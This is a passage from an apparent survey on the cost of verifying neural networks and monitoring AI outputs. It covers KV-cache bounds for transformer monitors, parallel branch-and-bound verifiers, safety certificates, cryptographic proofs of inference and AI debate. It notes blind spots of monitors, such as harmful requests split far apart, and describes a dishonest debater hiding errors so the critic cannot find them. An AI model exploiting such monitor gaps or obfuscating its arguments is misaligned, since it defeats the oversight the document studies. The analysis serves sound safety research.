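Transformers avoid this problem by storing information about every earlier token. For each token, an attention layer keeps two lists of d numbers, a key k and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a third list, the query q, and gives each earlier token a weight proportional to e^(q·k). Here q·k is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the query and that token's key. The layer's output is the weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache, which grows with every token.

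Could a monitor based on a transformer compress this cache? Haris and Onak prove that any algorithm that always computes the attention output to within a constant factor, with 90% probability, needs memory of order

d · min(n, e^d) bits,

where n is the number of tokens. When d is large compared with the logarithm of n, this is of order nd, so the memory must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

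In the proof, Alice has a table of bits with n rows and d columns. For each row, she feeds the algorithm a token whose value is that row and whose key is nearly perpendicular to the other keys. She then passes the algorithm's memory to Bob. To read row i, Bob feeds in a token whose query is a long vector in the direction of key i. Because the weights are exponential, almost all the weight goes to row i, and the output is almost exactly that row. For 100,000 tokens and the query length that Haris and Onak choose, the other tokens together get at most about 0.001% of the weight. Since the entries are only 0 or 1, Bob can still tell them apart if the output is off by a constant factor. He can read any row this way, so the memory must contain the whole table.

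A low-dimensional space can hold only a limited number of nearly perpendicular directions, which is why the formula contains e^d. With d = 5, for example, d · e^d is about 740, however long the text is. SubGen, an existing compression method, matches the bound in this range.

The bound describes how memory grows but gives little information about a particular model. The lemma that Haris and Onak use to find the keys requires more than 1,100 dimensions for 100,000 tokens, while a single attention unit often has around 100. The bound also allows compression by a constant factor. For 100,000 tokens and 1,200 dimensions, Alice's table has 120 million bits, or 15 megabytes, whereas keys and values with 16 bits per number take 480 megabytes.

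Some attention mechanisms give significant weight to only a few tokens. Haris and Onak show that this doesn't reduce the memory needed if those tokens can be anywhere in the text. A layer that uses only a fixed number of recent tokens can discard the rest, but a monitor built this way will miss a harmful request whose parts are far apart. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) proves a similar bound of order nd for a type of attention that compares more than two tokens at once.

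Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026) find in *The risk of KV cache compression* that once attention can pick out single tokens sharply, no compression method beats keeping a random sample across all cases unless it uses information about future queries, however repetitive the stored data are. A monitor often has such information. For example, a monitor that looks for a fixed list of phrases can discard everything else. A monitor that must compare each new passage with all the earlier ones doesn't have this advantage, but it can still avoid a second cache if it has access to the model's.

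### Trading time for memory

Verifying a feedforward network takes little memory if time doesn't matter, but a verifier with little memory may have to be slow. Complexity theorists have proved a weak version of this tradeoff for satisfiability, without relying on any unproven assumption. Ryan Williams showed that no algorithm solves satisfiability in n^1.8 steps on inputs of length n if its memory grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, even n^0.01.

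A simpler argument gives an exponent of √2, or about 1.41. Suppose satisfiability had an algorithm that takes n^c steps and very little memory. We could then replace any t-step computation that guesses its evidence with one that takes about t^c steps and doesn't guess. Since the new computation uses little memory, we can describe it by a list of snapshots of its memory. A computation of a trillion steps, for example, is correct if there is a list of a million snapshots such that, for every snapshot, a million steps lead from it to the next one. In general, this method takes about t^(c/2) steps, with a guess for "there is" and a check for "for every".

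The assumed algorithm can also do the "for every" check without trying each case, which raises the time to t^(c²/2). If c is less than √2, the exponent c²/2 is less than 1, so every computation that guesses could be made faster. The hierarchy theorem for such computations rules this out.

The bounds carry over to verification if we describe a network by listing only its non-zero weights. The one-layer network for a 3-SAT formula has two ReLU units per variable and one per clause, each with at most three non-zero weights, so its description is only slightly longer than the formula. A program can also compute any single weight from one variable or clause as the verifier needs it, without storing the network. A fast verifier with little memory would therefore give an equally fast solver for 3-SAT, which has the same lower bound. The numbers in the network can also be short. Alsmann and colleagues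 note that a similar construction uses only the values 0, ½ and 1, and needs just enough bits to count the clauses.

If the network's description includes all the zero weights, the bound becomes useless because it is less than the time needed to read the network. The network's size N then grows like the square of the number of variables n in the formula, so n^1.8 steps is only about N^0.9.

Even for lists of non-zero weights, the bound is far below the time researchers expect verification to take. For a description of a million symbols, N^1.8 is about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, which a computer can do in a minute or so. The bound also applies only to verifiers with much less memory than the network takes up. If a verifier has enough memory to store the network, nobody has proved, without an assumption such as ETH, that verification takes much longer than reading the weights.

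## How far can parallel hardware cut the waiting time?

A check with a million operations can take fewer than a million steps if many processors share the operations. The speedup depends on the check's work W (its total number of operations) and its span S (the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another).

### The processor bound

With p processors (p no longer stands for a failure rate), the waiting time T is at least the larger of W/p and S. In one step, p processors can do at most p operations, and no number of processors can shorten the chain. A simple rule comes close to this limit. If no processor ever sits idle while an operation is ready to run, then

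max(W/p, S) ≤ T ≤ W/p + S.

The upper limit holds because, in each step, either all p processors are busy or they do every operation that was ready. All p processors can be busy in at most W/p steps. Doing every ready operation shortens the longest remaining chain by one, which can happen at most S times.

For the small digit network, the work is 406,784 operations, counting additions and comparisons as well as multiplications, and the span is 22 steps. A hidden unit takes 12 steps, one to do all its multiplications at once, 10 to add the results in pairs and one to compare the sum with zero. An output unit takes 10 steps, one for its multiplications and 9 for its additions. A forward pass therefore takes between 407 and 429 steps with 1,000 processors, and 22 steps even with a million.

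Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, call the ratio W/S the parallelism of a computation. It indicates how many processors the computation can use effectively, about 18,500 for the digit network. They say work usually also determines the waiting time, because the number of processors is small compared with the work and W/p is therefore the larger term. They assume that all operations are equally fast and that fetching data from memory always takes the same time, so their model shows how times grow but can't predict them in seconds.

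One lower bound on the waiting time can be proved without any unproved assumptions. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so after t steps a result can depend on at most 2^t inputs. An output that depends on all 784 pixels therefore needs at least 10 steps. Bounds of this type grow only with the logarithm of the input's size, so they never imply a noticeable delay.

### Independent runs

Random sampling is the easiest check to speed up, because no run depends on another. On three million processors, the three million runs that rule out a failure rate of one in a million could finish in the time of one forward pass, plus 22 rounds of additions to count the failures. The total computation would be the same as on one processor.

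Randomized smoothing can also be split across processors. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on one processor. A hundred of these processors could do it in little more than a second, but they would still use 110 seconds of processor time in total. A service that certifies a million photographs a day would need about 1,270 of them running continuously, however it divided the work on each photograph.

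Methods that choose inputs more cleverly often have a longer span. An attack that follows gradients can't take its next step until it has the gradient at the current point. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) repeatedly runs a 500-step attack, so each attack needs 500 consecutive passes through the network. Extra processors can start more attacks from other points, but they can't make any one attack finish sooner. Parulekar and Liu's method for rare outputs has the same limit, because it breaks a rare event into steps that must follow one another.

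### Searching the activation patterns

The search for a counterexample also divides well, since each processor can check its own share of the activation patterns. But hardware that checks 10¹⁰ patterns per second would still need about 3.7 years for the 2⁶⁰ patterns of a network with 60 ReLU units. Doubling the hardware allows only one more unit in the same time, and a thousandfold increase allows ten. Checking all the patterns of the digit network's 256 hidden units in a day would take about 10⁶² machines of that speed.

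These figures are for brute force, which is not the best algorithm. If a verifier needed only 1.1^k steps for k units, doubling the hardware would let it handle seven more units in the same time. But as long as the work is exponential, a polynomial number of processors can't make the waiting time polynomial. One processor can simulate p processors in about p times as many steps, by running their steps in turn, so any lower bound on sequential time is also a lower bound on work. The exponential bounds that follow from ETH, divided by the number of processors, therefore apply to the waiting time too.

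Practical exact verifiers use branch and bound, which tries to rule out many patterns at once:

1. Use a relaxation to bound the output over the whole set of permitted inputs.
2. If the bound doesn't prove safety, choose a unit that can switch and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
3. Bound the output in each subproblem, discard those that are safe and split the others again.

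The open subproblems are independent, so a graphics processor can bound them in batches. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* handles up to 2,000 at a time. But the search starts with one subproblem, and each round of splitting at most doubles the number, so filling a batch of 1,024 takes ten rounds, or more if some subproblems turn out to be safe. One remedy is to split more aggressively early on. In part of its search, the verifier in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) turns the 50 best candidates into 400 subproblems in one iteration.

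Dividing the search among separate workers can also leave most of them idle, because one part may contain nearly all the hard cases. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues studied two ways of dividing the problem, by ranges of the inputs or by whether particular units are on or off. The current version of their tool, described in *Marabou 2.0* (2024), keeps dividing the problem as it runs and gives the new parts to idle workers. By default, it divides the input ranges only if the network has at most ten inputs.

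Marabou can also give every worker the whole problem with a different random seed and take the first answer. This helps when running times vary a lot. If a run is equally likely to take a minute or an hour, the chance that ten independent runs all take an hour is one in 1,024.

### Linear programs and P-completeness

Span is a property of an algorithm, so a long span may only mean that someone chose a poor algorithm. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs takes ten rounds. A program can also combine a state space model's updates for neighbouring tokens in pairs, even though each hidden state depends on the previous one. This takes some extra work, but a layer that reads 100,000 tokens then reaches its final state in 17 rounds of matrix products.

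Proving that a problem is P-complete gives evidence that it has no such shortcut. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it using very little memory. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of log n. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and NC would equal P. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025), which applies this theory to elections, notes that P-complete problems are widely believed to be inherently sequential. No one has proved this, just as no one has proved that P differs from NP.

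Computing a logic circuit's output for a given input is the standard example of a P-complete problem. ReLU units can imitate the circuit's gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), and "not a" is 1 − a. Running a ReLU network of unlimited depth is therefore P-complete too. Unless NC equals P, no general method can skip most of a very deep network's layers, so even a point check has to run through them in order.

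Linear programming is also P-complete, which matters for exact verification. Once the activation pattern is fixed, the verifier has to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution, a problem that *Walks on hyperplane arrangements and optimization of piecewise linear functions* (2019) cites as P-complete. So checking a single pattern may be hard to parallelize, even though the search over patterns is easy to split across processors. *A Massively Parallel Dynamic Programming for Approximate Rectangle Escape Problem* (2023) notes that linear programming in general stays P-complete even if an answer within a constant factor is enough. It also cites a parallel method that takes a constant number of rounds when the number of unknowns is fixed. With a fixed activation pattern, the unknowns are the network's inputs, so this method helps for a controller with only a few sensors.

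Despite the phrase "inherently sequential", P-completeness would still allow an algorithm that takes √n steps on enough processors. For n equal to a million, that is 1,000 steps, compared with about 400 for (log₂ n)², which would count as polylogarithmic. P-completeness therefore doesn't show that linear programs of practical size must be slow on parallel hardware. The evidence for that comes from experience with existing solvers, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes as hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

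### Replacing the linear program

The main advance in parallel verification was to replace linear programming with bound propagation, which carries a linear bound on the output backward through the layers. This takes mostly matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used bound propagation inside branch and bound and reported running up to five times as fast as the best verifiers of the time. But its bounds ignored the conditions added by splitting. If the search had assumed that a unit was on, the bound still covered inputs for which it was off. The verifier therefore considered many unnecessary subproblems and still needed a linear program solver to guarantee a verdict.

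Wang and colleagues found a way to include these conditions. Suppose bound propagation has shown that the output is at least 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The smallest value of this expression is −3. Suppose also that the search has assumed that a unit with the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ is on, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0, cannot increase the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the result is x₁, which is never below −1. If safety requires an output of at least −2, this proves the subproblem safe, which the old bound of −3 did not.

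The verifier has one such β for every unit it has split, and improves them all with 20 steps of gradient ascent. Every choice of β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps without losing soundness. With the best settings, the bound matches the linear program's, provided both start from the same ranges for the hidden units.

The 20 steps must run in sequence, but each can process a batch of subproblems. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that solved linear programs, using the same rule for choosing units in both. On the smallest of their three test networks, their verifier went through about 510,000 branches per property on average, while the older one went through about 1,000 and took ten times as long.

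### Measured speed-ups

Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on three small convolutional networks that sort colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Each network had 100 properties to verify, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the verifier's average times in seconds when it used a better rule for choosing units. The verifier ran on an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processor.

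| Network | Older verifier with linear programs | Beta-CROWN, 1 core | Beta-CROWN, 16 cores | Beta-CROWN, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 | 249 | 223 | 118 |
| Wide | 2,871 | 178 | 172 | 78 |
| Deep | 2,751 | 47 | 44 | 5.7 |

Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers based on linear programs. Much of this comes from the algorithm rather than parallel hardware. On the Base network, the new verifier running on a single core was more than nine times as fast as the older one, and a graphics processor only doubled its speed. The older verifier's times were reported by its developers, who may have used a slower machine. Using 16 cores instead of one saved little time, which Wang and colleagues suspect was due to the software library they used.

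The averages understate the graphics processor's speedup because they are mostly made up of timeouts. If a timeout counts as the full hour, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average on the Base network. The other 97 properties then took about 10 seconds each, compared with about 110 seconds each for the 96 that a single core solved.

The same experiment shows how quickly exponential growth offsets the gain from faster hardware. On the Base network, the graphics processor went through about 1,760 branches per second, compared with 32 for a single core. With this 56-fold increase, it solved one more property out of 100. The same increase would let a brute-force search cover about six more units in the same time.

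The graphics processor gave its largest speedup, a factor of eight, on the Deep network, where the search needed only 41 branches on average. That is too few subproblems to fill a batch of 1,024, so most of the speedup probably came from faster matrix products within each bound. Wang and colleagues expect larger networks to benefit more for the same reason.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent measurement. Its verifier proves that an attacker can't change an image's label by altering a few pixels, however much each one changes. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels. The verifier starts with large groups of these sets and splits only the groups it can't prove safe. Deng and colleagues ran it on four graphics processors with large batches, then on one graphics processor with one subproblem at a time. Most test cases allowed five or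 six altered pixels, and the time limit was 30 minutes for all but the largest network.

The parallel version verified 1,020 of 1,400 cases, and the version without parallelism verified 432. On one convolutional network with 3,604 units, tested with five altered pixels, the average time per verified image fell from 494 to 49 seconds, although the parallel version verified 23 more images. The slower version also used fewer samples to plan its search, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of parallelism.

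A better algorithm sometimes helped more than parallel hardware. On four of the fully connected networks, Deng and colleagues' verifier verified 268 cases without parallelism, while the best earlier verifier verified 201 with it. On convolutional networks, the two algorithms were about equally fast without parallelism, and most of the new verifier's advantage came from its large batches.

The neighbourhood check still takes an average of 49 seconds on four graphics processors, even though the network is tiny by current standards. That is too slow for most services, because the check has to run on every input.

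### Reading a text and writing one

Transformers are well suited to parallel hardware when processing input text. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, and adding up the contributions of 100,000 tokens in pairs takes 17 rounds. The work grows with the square of the text's length, but the span hardly grows.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate one pass of a transformer if the number of bits in each of its numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. The circuits use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. Because a threshold gate can have any number of inputs, the depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, which lies inside NC.

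The low span also limits what a single pass can compute. Unless TC⁰ equals P, no transformer of this type can solve a P-complete problem for inputs of every length. Suppose a model designs logic circuits, and the property to check is that the circuit outputs 0 for a certain input. A transformer monitor that reads the design in one pass must then make mistakes on some large circuits, although an ordinary program could check any of them in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that such results are asymptotic, so a transformer may still handle every input of the sizes that occur in practice.

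Their theorem covers a single pass, not a model that takes its own earlier output as input. A language model must compute each token of an answer before the next, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes in a row. A common shortcut has a smaller model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, which saves time when the predictions are right. But no shortcut can always cut the wait to polylogarithmic time on polynomially many processors unless NC equals P. This is because a transformer could evaluate a logic circuit by writing the value of one gate per token and looking up the earlier values it needs, which makes predicting its last token P-complete.

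A monitor can therefore read an answer much faster than the model can write it. How long the user waits depends mainly on what the system holds back. Suppose the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so that an answer of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds, and the monitor runs on its own processors:

| Monitor | First token reaches the user | Last token reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 s | 10 s |
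| Checks each token in 10 milliseconds and then releases it | 0.03 s | 10.01 s |
| Holds back the whole answer, then reads it in one pass of 0.1 seconds | 10.1 s | 10.1 s |
| Does the same, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict | 14.1 s | 14.1 s |

Checking token by token adds almost no delay, because the monitor checks one token while the model computes the next. It does add computation, and if the harm becomes apparent only in the last sentence, the user will already have read most of the answer. When the model can also take actions, such as deleting a file, the system can show the text immediately and hold back only the actions until the monitor has finished.

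More processors can run several monitors in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. They can do little to shorten the four seconds of reasoning in the last row, because the monitor also has to generate its tokens one at a time. However, a monitor that writes down intermediate results can do computations that don't fit in a single pass. It can evaluate the model's circuit one gate at a time, but its delay then grows with the number of gates.

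## Can a proof supplied by someone else make checking cheap?

A user can leave verification to someone else, such as the network's developer, and check only a certificate, which is data supplied with a verdict that lets others confirm it. For an unsafe network, a counterexample is enough. Unless NP equals coNP, no type of certificate is short for every safe network, but checking a long one may still take less time than the original search. A user who accepts a tiny chance of error can save much more time.

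### What a proof of safety contains

An exact verifier that splits units into "on" and "off" cases can record its search as a tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to the verifier Marabou. Each branching point corresponds to a unit, and each leaf contains a short argument that its case is impossible.

Their example is a network with two hidden units, one after the other. The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The first unit has the weighted sum z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs h₁. The second has the weighted sum z₂ = −2h₁, and its output is the network's output. The claim is that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A counterexample would have to fall into one of three cases:

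- The first unit is off. Then z₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- The first unit is on and the second is off. Then the output is 0, which is outside the range.
- Both units are on. Then z₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁.

To rule out the last case, we write the equations as x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0, z₁ − h₁ = 0 and −2h₁ − z₂ = 0. Multiplying them by −2, −2 and 1 and adding them up gives

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0.

But the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't be 0. The leaf only needs to contain the multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible.

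The checker confirms that the top of the tree describes the right network and property, that every branching point covers both "on" and "off", and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. It never has to search or solve a linear program. Real proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter limits that the verifier derived for individual units during its search. Each lemma comes with its own multipliers and the name of a rule from an agreed list.

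A certificate also protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, because the user has to trust only the much simpler checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs and a machine-checked proof that the checker is sound.

### Proof sizes and checking times

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Marabou found 113 of 180 properties safe, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed each of these in under 20 seconds. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time. Checking was faster than verifying "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean checking took either a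 third or two thirds of the time.

Memory was a bigger problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that with 16 gigabytes, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu properties. Many of the stored lemmas were unnecessary. The new method traces which lemmas each contradiction uses and deletes the others. It also removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if the left side of an equation is at most −2 with a lemma and at most −1 without it, the contradiction doesn't need that lemma.

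The table shows averages before and after minimization. A proof's size is its number of lists of multipliers, one for each leaf or lemma.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 2.6 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
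| Language (SafeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

The verification times include unsafe networks, while the checking times cover only safe ones, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Even so, the CORA results suggest that checking an unminimized proof can take about as long as finding it.

These proofs are far larger than the networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, or 0.1 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Each list has about 600 multipliers, so even a minimized proof would take up about 250 megabytes if every multiplier were written out. The number of leaves can also grow exponentially with the number of units. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes limiting this growth by proving the property for a simplified network, then proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

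### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks a prover random questions instead of reading a fixed document. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof in which the verifier needs only polynomial time. These problems include proving that a ReLU network is safe. The result doesn't require NP to equal coNP, because the verifier has a tiny chance of accepting a false claim.

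The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. The formula "x or y" becomes

g(x, y) = x + y − xy,

which is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up g over the four assignments gives 3, the number of satisfying assignments. For a network built from a 3-SAT formula, "safe" means that this sum is 0.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum for "x or y" is 3. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 101. One round goes as follows:

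1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and sends the result as a polynomial in x. An honest prover sends s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates s(5) = 6.
4. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6, a claim with one variable fewer.

In the next round, the verifier replaces y with a random number too. It can then calculate g at that single point and compare the result with the prover's answer.

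Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4. Sending x + 1 would fail step 2, so it sends something else, such as 2x + 1. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so they differ at the verifier's random number with probability 100/101. If that number is 5, the prover has to defend a sum of 11 when the true sum is 6. The prover can't choose a polynomial to match at the verifier's number, because the verifier picks the number only after receiving the polynomial.

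For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 100 rounds, with polynomials of degree at most 400. If the prime is larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The verifier reads about 40,000 coefficients, which takes a computer almost no time. But a prover that adds up the values directly must go through 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, assignments in the first round.

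A better-designed prover could improve on this, but there is a limit. Running the prover and the verifier on the same computer gives an ordinary verification algorithm, so every lower bound on verification that allows for randomized algorithms also applies to their combined work.

Some problems are too hard to check in polynomial time, even with help from a prover that has unlimited computing power. The converse of Shamir's theorem says that any problem with an interactive proof and a polynomial-time verifier is in PSPACE. Verifying certain transformers on texts of every length is EXPSPACE-complete, so it has no such proof. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

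### Proving which model produced an output

The prover's task is much easier if the claim is only that a particular network gives a particular output for one input. The prover then has to run the network once and prove that it ran the network correctly.

In practical systems, the prover usually sends everything in one message, and a cryptographic hash of its earlier data replaces the verifier's random questions. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to training, the prover then can't substitute other weights or claim a value that the committed weights don't produce. This guarantee holds only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

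*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the language model Llama-2-7B. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. Running a model with seven billion weights on a text of 2,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. Someone with the weights and such a processor could therefore rerun the model in less time than it takes to check the proof, so the proof is useful to people who lack the weights or the processor.

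The same paper proposes a method that takes less computation. The provider commits to all the internal values of a run and reveals those along a path through the network, together with the weights needed to check them. Checking took 12.4 milliseconds, and committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds. But each check covers only the part of the computation on that path, so it gives a different guarantee from a proof of the whole run.

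*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer. Once the forward pass is finished, different machines can work on these proofs at the same time. Checking the proofs for 12 layers takes about 22 milliseconds in sequence, or 2 milliseconds in parallel.

None of these proofs shows that an output is safe. If the committed model gives dangerous advice, the provider can prove correctly that the advice came from that model. To show safety, the provider has to combine the proof with a separate check:

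- If the developer has proved that the committed network is safe on all permitted inputs, a proof of inference shows that this result applies to the output the user received.
- If the provider uses a monitor, it can prove that the monitor ran and approved the output. The monitor may still have been wrong.

A cryptographic proof could also confirm that a checker accepted a 250-megabyte safety proof, so users wouldn't have to read it. But the developer would have to produce a proof about the checker's entire run, which would take far longer than running the checker.

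### Debate

Interactive proofs need a precise definition of what is being checked. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which a verifier can consult but can't write down as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that Shamir's theorem fails in general when a computation includes such consultations. They use two competing AI models instead, an idea that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In the simplest version, the debate has three steps:

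1. The proponent works through the problem and writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic goes through the same steps and either accepts the result or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgement.

For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a question, and the number of questions put to people stays constant. Naming one step of a million-step argument, for example, takes 20 bits. An honest critic can win even against a proponent with unlimited computing power, because a false conclusion requires at least one wrong step, and the critic can find that step by redoing the work.

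The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict people's answers accurately, that the models can write out the whole argument in steps people could check, and that people always give the same answer to the same question. If answers vary at random, the number of questions depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in them. For a fixed sensitivity the number is still constant, but in the printed protocol that constant is about 20 million samples for a sensitivity of 1.

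Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human judge mainly for training. When the model is in use, the system accepts the proponent's answer unless the critic objects. Each answer requires a complete written argument and a second model to check it, which takes more computation than producing the answer alone.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a logic circuit with m gates can compute the answer, a judge can settle a debate by reading log₂ m + 3 bits, which give the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The paper also gives an unconditional lower bound. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads t bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, has at most about 2^t different bits that could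 be read. Proving a slightly higher bound of log₂ n + 6 for any problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound on circuit size is about 5n, so this would be a breakthrough. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Debates that skip most of the argument

Writing out every step may take too long. In a recursive debate, the proponent instead splits a claim into smaller claims, the critic picks one, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly. But a dishonest proponent can hide an error where neither side can find it. For example, it can claim that a number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. The critic can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but finding the range that contains a factor may be infeasible.

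*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the critic estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. The proponent must then find a wrong estimate, which it can't do if it can't locate the error either. The critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q smaller claims, which is about a billion for q = 10. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and an argument can win only if it doesn't depend too heavily on any small group of claims. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the main theorem defined this condition.

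*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one for every question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and the proponent says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misrepresented, so a critic who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the proponent says that only 50 do, a single error could change the result, so the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

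In general, the critic catches an error at each level with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. With d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, so about 300 debates give a 99% chance of catching the error. The full argument would have 99³ (about 970,000) claims at the lowest level.

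Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption. If the lowest-level questions are all different and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, a checker that is right 99% of the time must consult human judgement at least 0.98 ρ^d times. With fewer consultations, it would too often miss a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion. This count includes both the critic's and the judge's consultations, so it doesn't contradict the constant number of questions in the 2023 protocol, where the critic checks every step itself.

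The method saves nothing when every smaller claim has to be true, because ρ then equals the number of claims. A branch-and-bound safety proof has this form because a single wrong leaf can contain a counterexample, so checking a few leaves at random is not enough.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two models will have equal abilities and whether one will be truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if changing any small fraction ε of the human answers would not change the conclusion. Under cryptographic assumptions, the verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had earlier shown that no such proof system works for all computations that consult a black box, so some condition of this kind is necessary.

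### Which costs disappear

Certificates save the most computation when many people need the same verdict. If 1,000 users each verified an average ACAS Xu property themselves, they would use about 74 hours of processor time in total. If they checked the developer's minimized proof instead, they would use about two hours in total, plus five minutes for the developer to do the full search and produce the proof.

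A neighbourhood check gets no such saving, because each new input needs a new proof. The user has to wait for the prover to finish and then for the checker. Handing the work to a faster machine can shorten this wait, but the proof adds to it.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the provider or have access to the weights, but they require much more computation from the provider. Debate mainly saves human time. Two models do all the reading and writing, so a person may need to judge only one step instead of reading a million.

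## What do verifiers and monitors cost in practice?

Although worst-case bounds grow exponentially, exact verifiers now solve more than 90% of the problems in their annual competition, most of them within minutes. The competition's networks are far smaller than current language models, which companies check with monitors instead. These monitors add a fraction of the model's own computation but do not guarantee safety.

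### Branch and bound in current tools

The best verifiers combine branch and bound with an attack. They run the attack first, searching for a counterexample by following gradients from several starting points. If it fails, they compute which units can switch between active and inactive over the permitted inputs. They then repeatedly bound the output and split on those units until every subproblem is proved safe, a counterexample is found or time runs out.

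Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, that computes

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 1).

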